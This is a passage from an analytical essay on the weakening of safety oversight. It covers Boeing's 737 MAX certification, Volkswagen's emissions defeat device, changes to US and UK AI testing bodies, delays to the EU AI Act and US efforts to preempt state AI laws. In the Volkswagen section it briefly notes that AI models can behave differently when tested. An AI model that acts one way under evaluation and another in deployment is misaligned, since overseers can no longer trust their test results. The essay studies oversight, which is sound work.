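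Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In January 2020 an expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded that the FAA followed its procedures and should keep delegating. Boeing and the FAA also said the certification complied with the rules. The House report's answer is that the rules themselves need repair if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months. This seems right, though it doesn't show that delegation was the rules' main fault.

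In December 2020 Congress passed a law that kept delegation but tightened it:

- The FAA must approve each person who acts for it inside a company.
- Companies face penalties if they interfere with that person's work.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command.
- Manufacturers' employees who report safety problems have legal protection.

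Congress also required any airliner certified after December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. When two later versions of the 737 MAX were going to miss that deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. The FAA took over the final approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and began handing part of that work back to Boeing in September 2025.

Barkett and colleagues, who treat the 737 MAX as a case of normalised deviance, argue that AI developers now certify themselves much as Boeing did. The comparison makes AI oversight look stronger than it is. The FAA could keep an aircraft off the market, and it delegated part of that power under detailed rules. Most governments have no such power over AI models. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can usually trace a mechanical failure to its cause, whereas AI failures are more diffuse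 and harder to measure. A harmful AI model might therefore stay in use longer than the 737 MAX did.

### A product that detects the test

Volkswagen evaded American emissions tests without controlling a laboratory or misleading an inspector about a design change. American regulators limit cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides because they cause smog and damage people's lungs. Manufacturers run most of the certification tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of them. During a test, the car stands on rollers indoors while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds.

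From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesel cars in the United States contained software that could detect an emissions test. It checked measurements including speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. If the measurements matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it weakened them, which reduced wear on the exhaust system and made the cars cheaper and more convenient to run.

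Engineers at West Virginia University exposed this while testing cars for another purpose. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid the university about $70,000 to test three diesel cars on the road because it wanted to show European governments that diesels could meet strict American limits. The engineers carried portable instruments in the cars, a technology the university had helped develop after an earlier scandal over truck engines.

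The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within it, so ordinary driving alone could not explain the Volkswagen results. Both Volkswagens passed when the engineers tested them on rollers in a California government laboratory.

The university published its results in May 2014. It had found a large discrepancy but not the software that caused it, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars. California's regulator tested repaired cars on the road and with altered laboratory cycles, and found that their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the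 scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. The European Union added a road test for new models in 2017, and the EPA told manufacturers that it would begin testing cars in ways it would not announce beforehand.

AI models can also behave differently when tested, even if nobody programmed them to. A regulator that found such a difference might therefore find no equivalent of Volkswagen's software and no one who had clearly committed fraud. The AI equivalent of a road test is also less clear. The engineers could measure the same gas on the road as in the laboratory and compare it with a legal limit. Testers can't safely wait to see whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, so they have to use substitutes, and developers can dispute what the results mean.

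### How each deception came to light

| Case | Who paid the tester | Who could publish | Who exposed the problem | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | The state | The state | Researchers who obtained state files | About 15 years |
| Russia | The state | The laboratory, through WADA's database | Insiders and journalists, then McLaren | At least 2011 to 2015 |
| Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, which lacked key information | Accident investigators | About six years from the 2013 plan to the grounding |
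| Volkswagen | Volkswagen | Regulators, and any outsider who tested a car | University engineers | About seven years |

In every case the official tester depended on money from the party under test or from a state that wanted that party to win. Such dependence is a warning sign, but it can't be the whole explanation, because many companies that pay for their own tests report the results honestly. The university's engineers also worked for a group with its own interests, but that group had no stake in Volkswagen passing, and other people could repeat the measurements, which protected their work.

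Volkswagen's deception was the only one that outsiders discovered by measurement. They could test an ordinary car on the road and publish the results without asking Volkswagen or the EPA. Outsiders had no such access to athletes' urine, so exposing Russia's scheme depended on people who had taken part in it. Airlines flew the 737 MAX every day, but their pilots could hardly check a system they did not know existed.

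Independent measurement still helped in the Russian case by making the insiders' accounts hard to dismiss. Rodchenkov had run the laboratory and had reasons to shift the blame, but he could not have put male DNA into a female hockey player's stored sample after he left Russia. Measurement alone did not end either deception. Volkswagen held out for 16 months after the university published, until regulators threatened its sales. After the second 737 MAX crash, China, the European Union and other authorities grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, which shows the value of having more than one regulator with the power to act. But before the crashes, many of those regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's certification.

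These cases may make such deceptions seem easier to uncover than they are, since nobody can study the ones that are still hidden. The East German records might have stayed secret for much longer if the state had survived.

Outsiders can test a publicly available AI model without the developer's help, but they can't test one that a company uses only internally. A company can also change a model that it runs on its own computers from one day to the next, so an outside tester who gets a different result from the developer may be unable to show that both tested the same model.

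## How the United States and Britain changed their AI testing bodies

Government testing bodies are among the few outsiders that can examine an AI model before its release, and they depend on developers for access. A government can weaken such a body without closing it by changing its mandate, budget, leadership, freedom to publish or reporting line. Between June 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration changed all of these at the US centre except the budget, which it left small. Britain narrowed its institute's mandate but let it keep publishing and gave it far more funding than the US centre received.

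### A new mandate and two lost directors

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published the results of their joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mandate. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the department's aim to identify "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad". CAISI also became the industry's main federal contact for testing. It kept working on American models, and in January the House Science Committee (2026) described it as testing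 the most advanced American and foreign ones. NIST listed a new agreement under which CAISI would help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies buy. The 2025 change redirected CAISI's work but did not obviously reduce it.

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House asked him to resign four days later. Several news outlets reported his removal, but the reason is less certain. Some officials thought the White House removed him because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its safeguards for the Pentagon. His recent job could also have been a conflict of interest, since CAISI tests models from both Anthropic and its competitors.

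His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* cites an Axios report that Fall confirmed his resignation, but gives no reason for it. The Commerce Department said it might name a permanent director within weeks. In November the Associated Press reported that it still had not, and that the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director.

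### The June order and the halt to publication

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. The announcement then disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Unnamed sources cited by the Hindustan Times said White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order. The removal does not show that anyone cancelled the agreements.

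Trump signed that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, about the process. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order doesn't list Commerce among those the director consults about that decision, and it never mentions CAISI. NIST deferred to the NSA when it adopted Dual EC, but it had the final say, which the June order gives to the NSA.

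Under the executive order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order rules out compulsory licensing. It covers only cyber abilities, so it doesn't replace tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

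Within about a week, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Some of their colleagues objected that the order directed a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped.

The halt was not complete, although the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. CAISI's (2026) assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, includes a stock market valuation dated 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it after the halt began. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint evaluation by CAISI and UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which came out in July. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

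The loss therefore seems to be mainly in public assessments of American models. One would expect this from a government that wants to expose its rival's weaknesses and protect its own companies. It could also have an innocent explanation, since anyone can download these Chinese models and look for their flaws, whereas developers share unreleased American models in confidence.

### How officials bypassed CAISI over Fable and Mythos

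Later in June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic end foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models at the time, citing national security. CAISI is part of the department, but Transformer reports that it had only a peripheral role. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities involved. His staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but their findings apparently had little influence.

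The decision instead came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders. Politico named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none of them worked for CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI also played little part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

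This account relies largely on reports of private discussions. CAISI's results are not public, so its testers may well have agreed with the restriction. The restriction was much tougher than anything CAISI could have imposed, so it is hard to call the episode a simple weakening of AI safety. The episode shows that a government can act against a model without giving its own testers much say. Outsiders then have no way to judge whether the evidence justified the decision.

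### The undisclosed framework of August 2026

The June order also required a voluntary framework for testing, and the White House said on 3 August that it had finalised one. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using them. Four days later, Tucker (2026) wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details remained confidential. The White House had still not released the document as of 10 September, according to CBS News.

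The order roughly outlines a framework that should let developers ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose the trusted partners that will use it first. Much more is unknown, including what the tests will be, which threshold makes a model covered, and whether a bad result would have consequences. Since the order rules out licensing, the government would presumably need other powers, such as export controls, to stop a release.

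CAISI may have a substantial role in this framework. Transformer reported in the summer that CAISI's role would be "crucial", and Reuters reported in October that it had a role. But officials could later raise the threshold or drop a test without the public noticing.

### A new name and a new reporting line

By 12 October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the term appears in the title of an order he signed on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear whether the centre's mandate also changed.

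On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If so, the White House was already helping to run it at about the time Burns lost his job.

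In November two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits the October report, but both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

Ron Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in an October letter that the Commerce Department had weakened a protection for its scientists in August by quietly removing explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. His letter is mostly about official statistics, but he includes NIST among the agencies whose work the public needs to be able to trust.

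| Date | Step | Lever | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Mandate | Confirmed by the Commerce Department |
| April 2026 | Burns leaves after four days | Leadership | Several outlets report the removal; the motive comes from unnamed officials |
| May 2026 | The announcement of testing agreements disappears | Publication | The removal was visible; the White House's part in it comes from unnamed sources |
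| June 2026 | An executive order gives the NSA the main decision | Mandate | Confirmed by the published order |
| June 2026 | Officials halt published assessments | Publication | Unnamed sources; assessments of two Chinese models appeared later |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns | Leadership | Confirmed by Fall, according to Axios |
| By October 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Name, and perhaps mandate | Reported by Reuters and the Associated Press |
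| October and November 2026 | Staff begin to answer to the White House | Reporting line | Unnamed current and former officials; not publicly confirmed |

Rivalry with China explains only some of these changes. It fits the 2025 mandate and the choice of models in the assessments published after June. The other steps seem to have more to do with alarm at what Mythos could do in a cyberattack, the feud with Anthropic, and competition among officials for control of model testing.

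### Britain's institute

When Britain's body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, the government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, especially those affecting security, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its mandate, much as CAISI's was narrowed a few months later, but the two bodies fared quite differently afterwards.

UK AISI has much more funding than CAISI. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's in July 2026, and the Associated Press put it at about eight times in November. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer counted about $15 million for CAISI, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, while the Associated Press counted only the centre's regular $10 million. Both imply that Britain spends roughly $80–90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. A bill in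 Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and a draft proposal would authorise $100 million.

UK AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may still have found some, because developers can leave a tester's confidential results out of these documents.

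UK AISI has also kept telling the public about dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that in 2025 models began to complete cyber tasks that usually require at least ten years' experience. Models could also finish hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. AISI has published a large study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people.

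UK AISI has published while working closely with politicians and intelligence officials, so a testing body can evidently do both. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director.

The international network of testing bodies has dropped "safety" from its name as well. Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes a scientific exchange, which the network had largely been already, since it could not require its members or any developer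 to do anything. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 suggests that American and British testers were still working together after the June halt.

### Testing a rival's model

CAISI's work just before the halt included an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but about eight months behind the American frontier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had concluded in 2025 that the company's earlier models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

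To get this figure, CAISI borrowed a statistical method from school examinations, in which models are the students and benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted the capabilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly 12 times as high. Overall, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months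 earlier.

The gap came mainly from three tests:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |

In mathematics, V4 scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three tests.

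CAISI took several precautions against bias. It chose its tests before seeing the results, gave models comparable computing budgets, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also published a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. But outsiders can't freely rerun PortBench or the ARC-AGI-2 test, because their questions are not public. This stops developers from training on the answers, but it also means readers must trust a government centre with an interest in the result. CAISI promised a fuller account of its method soon, and the administration halted the centre's publications the following month.

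Other estimates of the lag are similar. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. DeepSeek admitted to a lag of about three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Sources disagree more about the trend. CAISI's chart shows the United States pulling further ahead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with an index from the independent company Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly constant gap, and says CAISI probably has a political agenda. The disagreement is weak evidence of a political agenda, because the two indices may combine different tests. In cybersecurity alone, UK AISI found the gap narrowing. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models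 on Cyber?* puts V4 and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The Moscow laboratory had a reason to make its own country's athletes look clean, whereas CAISI might be tempted to make a foreign model look weak. Bias in CAISI's result would be easier to expose because other testers can download V4 and examine it themselves, as UK AISI did. They can't download an unreleased American model, so a national testing body has the most freedom to mislead about models of that kind.

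### The defence of secrecy and White House control

The administration has a serious argument for keeping test results from the public. By November 2026, AI systems could find software vulnerabilities so quickly that the rush to patch them was disrupting banks, airlines and federal agencies. A report explaining which model could exploit which kind of system might help attackers before the patches were ready. Developers may also be more open with testers who won't publish what they learn. These reasons justify withholding details, perhaps for months, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding a general summary or the rules of the testing framework. Britain's institute publishes summaries without apparent harm.

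Critics sometimes underrate the argument for moving CAISSI closer to the White House. A White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Fable and Mythos decision supports this, since a centre inside Commerce tested the model and was then largely ignored. Commerce is not a neutral place for a testing body either, because its main mission is to promote economic growth. Some people who favour the move also think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. Leung's position in Britain shows how a testing body can gain influence through an adviser close to the head of government.

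Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the centre has little protection against it because no law sets out its responsibilities and it has no permanent director. Its purpose is also becoming less clear as the administration encourages companies to rely on internal teams and outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials discussed this approach with the signatories of the White House accord on 3 December.

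Influence that depends on a powerful patron can also disappear quickly. In November the White House replaced Cairncross, one of the two officials to whom CAISSI's staff were supposed to report. Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person familiar with the change cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A law defining the centre's duties and funding would give it a firmer position, and Democrats, who have accused the administration of deferring too much to technology companies, will control Congress from January 2027.

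## How AI laws and technical standards are delayed and diluted

A law gives a safety norm a firmer basis than an executive order does, but legislators can postpone a law's requirements before they take effect, and the people who write the technical details can make those requirements easy to meet. Most of the evidence of such delay and dilution comes from the European Union because it has the most developed AI law. Many of the AI Act's strictest requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and the EU postponed them less than a week before that date.

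### Why the standards were late

The AI Act places most of its requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or form part of a medical device. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. But the Act often doesn't specify how far these measures must go. For example, it requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without defining an acceptable level.

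Legislators left these details to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests a standard from a European standards organisation and, if satisfied with the result, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that anyone who follows the standard complies with the matching part of the law. Companies can comply in other ways, but Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicts in *Bias baked in* (2025) that most will follow the standards because that is easiest. Most providers of high-risk systems will also assess their own compliance, so if a standard is weak, there could be few other checks.

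The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. It gives a presumption of compliance with only one article of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). CEN and CENELEC were still working on the other standards.

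The original deadline was probably unrealistic. It allowed 23 months, but a European standard takes about six years on average, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), which describes a Commission plan to cut the average to four. The task was also unusual because harmonised standards had mostly dealt with physical safety, such as whether a toy catches fire, and nobody had used them to show that a product respects fundamental rights.

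The European Commission also caused some of the delay by insisting on better standards. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope and level of detail. It also considered ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, but rejected it because the standard's concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. Accepting it would have been faster but would have diluted the law.

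### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. They don't publish a list of its members, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or employer. Corporate Europe Observatory searched online profiles, mostly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they took part:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
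| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each. Huawei was the only Chinese company in the count.

A large company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, which lets it speak through several delegations. One participant described a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants don't have to disclose their clients.

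In its reply to the Ombudsman, however, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Yet a few months earlier it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. Neither count is reliable, because the profiles miss anyone who doesn't advertise their role, and the questionnaire's results depend on who answers and how consultants describe themselves. The Commission holds no official figures. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked it to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

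Industry belongs on such a committee, since its engineers know how the systems work and its companies will have to follow the standards. But as with the committee behind Dual EC, outsiders can't tell who proposed a JTC 21 requirement or whom that person represents. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants preferred standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements.

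### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act. The Commission argued that the lack of standards and delays in appointing national authorities would raise companies' costs and slow innovation. According to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the proposal was one of ten packages to simplify EU law, on subjects from farming to defence, that followed a call by EU leaders.

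Businesses had been asking for a delay to the EU's AI Act for months. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, requested a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause, partly because the standards were missing. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to assess credit, were pleased with the delay.

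The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. Its main effects on the timetable were:

| Duty or power | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
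| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The Commission had wanted a more flexible timetable. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the high-risk duties would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the new dates in the table. This would have given committee members who wanted a delay a reason to work slowly. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, removed that incentive by fixing the dates.

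The Council of the EU's text of the law cites the late standards as a reason for the postponement. But the duties could legally have started without the standards, though companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept. The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so.

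The delay will also have a lasting effect, because a high-risk system that goes on sale before the new date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this exemption applies to each type and model. A company that introduces a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements. Under the original timetable, the exemption would have covered only tools introduced before August 2026. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless.

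Parts of the Omnibus strengthened the law. The Omnibus banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and it gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It did not postpone the duties on developers of the most capable models, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

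As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It relied instead on a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about 1,000 participants. Providers can show compliance by following the code, but they aren't legally presumed to comply, as they would be if they followed a harmonised standard.

The code went through three public drafts and became final on 10 July 2025, two months late and three weeks before the duties began. It had become narrower in some respects. The second draft required developers of the most capable models to always assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The final compulsory list covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. The code requires outside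 evaluators to test these models, but exempts a developer if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blamed the technology companies for weakening the code. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* summarises their claim that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had privileged access to the drafting. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes them as saying these companies had "structural advantages" from early on. Developers attended separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting, but the experts needed technical information from them, so access alone doesn't show that lobbying caused a particular change. Corporate Europe Observatory was also behind the count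 of JTC 21's members and the complaint to the Ombudsman, so these criticisms do not come from independent sources.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, particularly the parts on copyright. This suggests that companies that resisted the code did not always object to safety testing. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The US government also opposed the code, calling it hostile to innovation.

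Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from a developer, evaluate its model, restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also has to investigate before it can fine anyone, so the first few months are weak evidence of how strictly it will enforce the rules.

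Enforcement is less certain for rules left to national authorities, such as the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Those authorities gained their powers on the same day, but Data Protection Report (2026) notes that a country can start enforcing the rules only once it has set up its authority.

### American attempts to override state laws

The United States has no general federal AI law, and the main dispute is over whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI. In March 2025, Google asked for federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state rules could harm competitiveness and national security.

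In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned most state regulation of AI for ten years. Supporters said that without the ban the United States could lose the AI race to China. Congress can do this because valid federal law overrides state law. But many states objected, including some with Republican governments, and in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A later attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill also failed.

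Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them. The order also called for a proposed federal law to replace the state rules.

The legal basis for this is much weaker. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with existing federal law or unconstitutionally burdens interstate trade. The Supreme Court made the trade argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs even though most of the pork sold there comes from other states. States can also challenge new conditions on federal money if Congress did not authorise them. State AI laws therefore remain in force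 unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them, and from January 2027 a bill overriding them would have to pass a Congress under Democratic control. The order may still discourage states that can't afford a lawsuit or the loss of funding.

### Whether China moved the same way

China also relaxed its rules for generative AI services open to the public before issuing them in July 2023. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that the final version left out the draft's general licensing requirement and its unrealistic demand that AI output always be accurate. He cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China is deliberately lenient to give its companies an advantage.

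China's cabinet included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. It dropped the law from its 2025 plan, which referred only vaguely to legislation for the healthy development of AI. China's delay differs from Europe's because China had never passed its law.

China has meanwhile continued to add narrower binding rules. The 2023 rules still require companies to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, and an amendment to the cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 refers to AI safety and ethics. These rules mainly address political control, fraud and public order, so they may do little to prevent a catastrophe. But they show that China has not given up regulating AI for the sake of speed. In some ways it requires more of a chatbot before release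 than American federal law does.

China's reasons for its choices are hard to establish. Abiri acknowledges that the government deliberates in secret, so scholars have to infer its motives from speeches and rule changes. Speeches can be read in more than one way. In a speech in April 2025, Xi Jinping both urged officials to master core AI technologies and warned them of unprecedented risks.

### Abiri's argument and the strongest reply

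Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts national security as the goal and argues that deregulation fails to achieve it. In his view, the belief rests on three assumptions, all of them mistaken:

- The country that deregulates will gain a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly, and cites a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
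- Rules slow innovation substantially. He argues that clear rules can attract investment and reduce uncertainty, and he draws on research into environmental law, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
- A faster country is a safer one. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons easier to build after that. In the long term, he thinks it would encourage countries to deploy AI they can't control.

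If every major power reasons this way, each removes its own safeguards and all of them become less safe, which explains his title.

Abiri is right that leads are short, but his figure overstates how much the American lead has shrunk. It comes from a ranking based on users' votes for the better of two chatbot answers. On harder tasks, CAISI's tests found a gap of about eight months.

The best argument for delaying or weakening AI laws is that falling behind a less careful rival is itself a safety risk. If a national law slows a country's own developers enough for a less careful developer abroad to reach a dangerous capability first, everyone is exposed to that developer's mistakes. A country with the best model for finding software flaws can also patch its own systems before an opponent has a comparable model. A leader with time to spare can use some of it for safety, and it has more influence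 over any international agreement. Dario Amodei made part of this case to Congress in 2023, when he warned that a pause would give power to adversaries with different values.

AI's rapid spread is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If a foreign model with similar abilities is free to download eight months later, a domestic law only delays the danger. His best answer is that some rules work regardless of who built the model. For example, he supports screening synthetic DNA orders, which can stop someone from obtaining a pathogen, even one designed with a foreign model. Such rules also do little to slow AI developers, so the opposing case gives no reason to drop them.

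The argument for removing a rule because a rival is less careful holds only if the rival really is less careful and the rule causes enough delay to matter. China's rules make the first condition less obvious.

### What rules cost in speed

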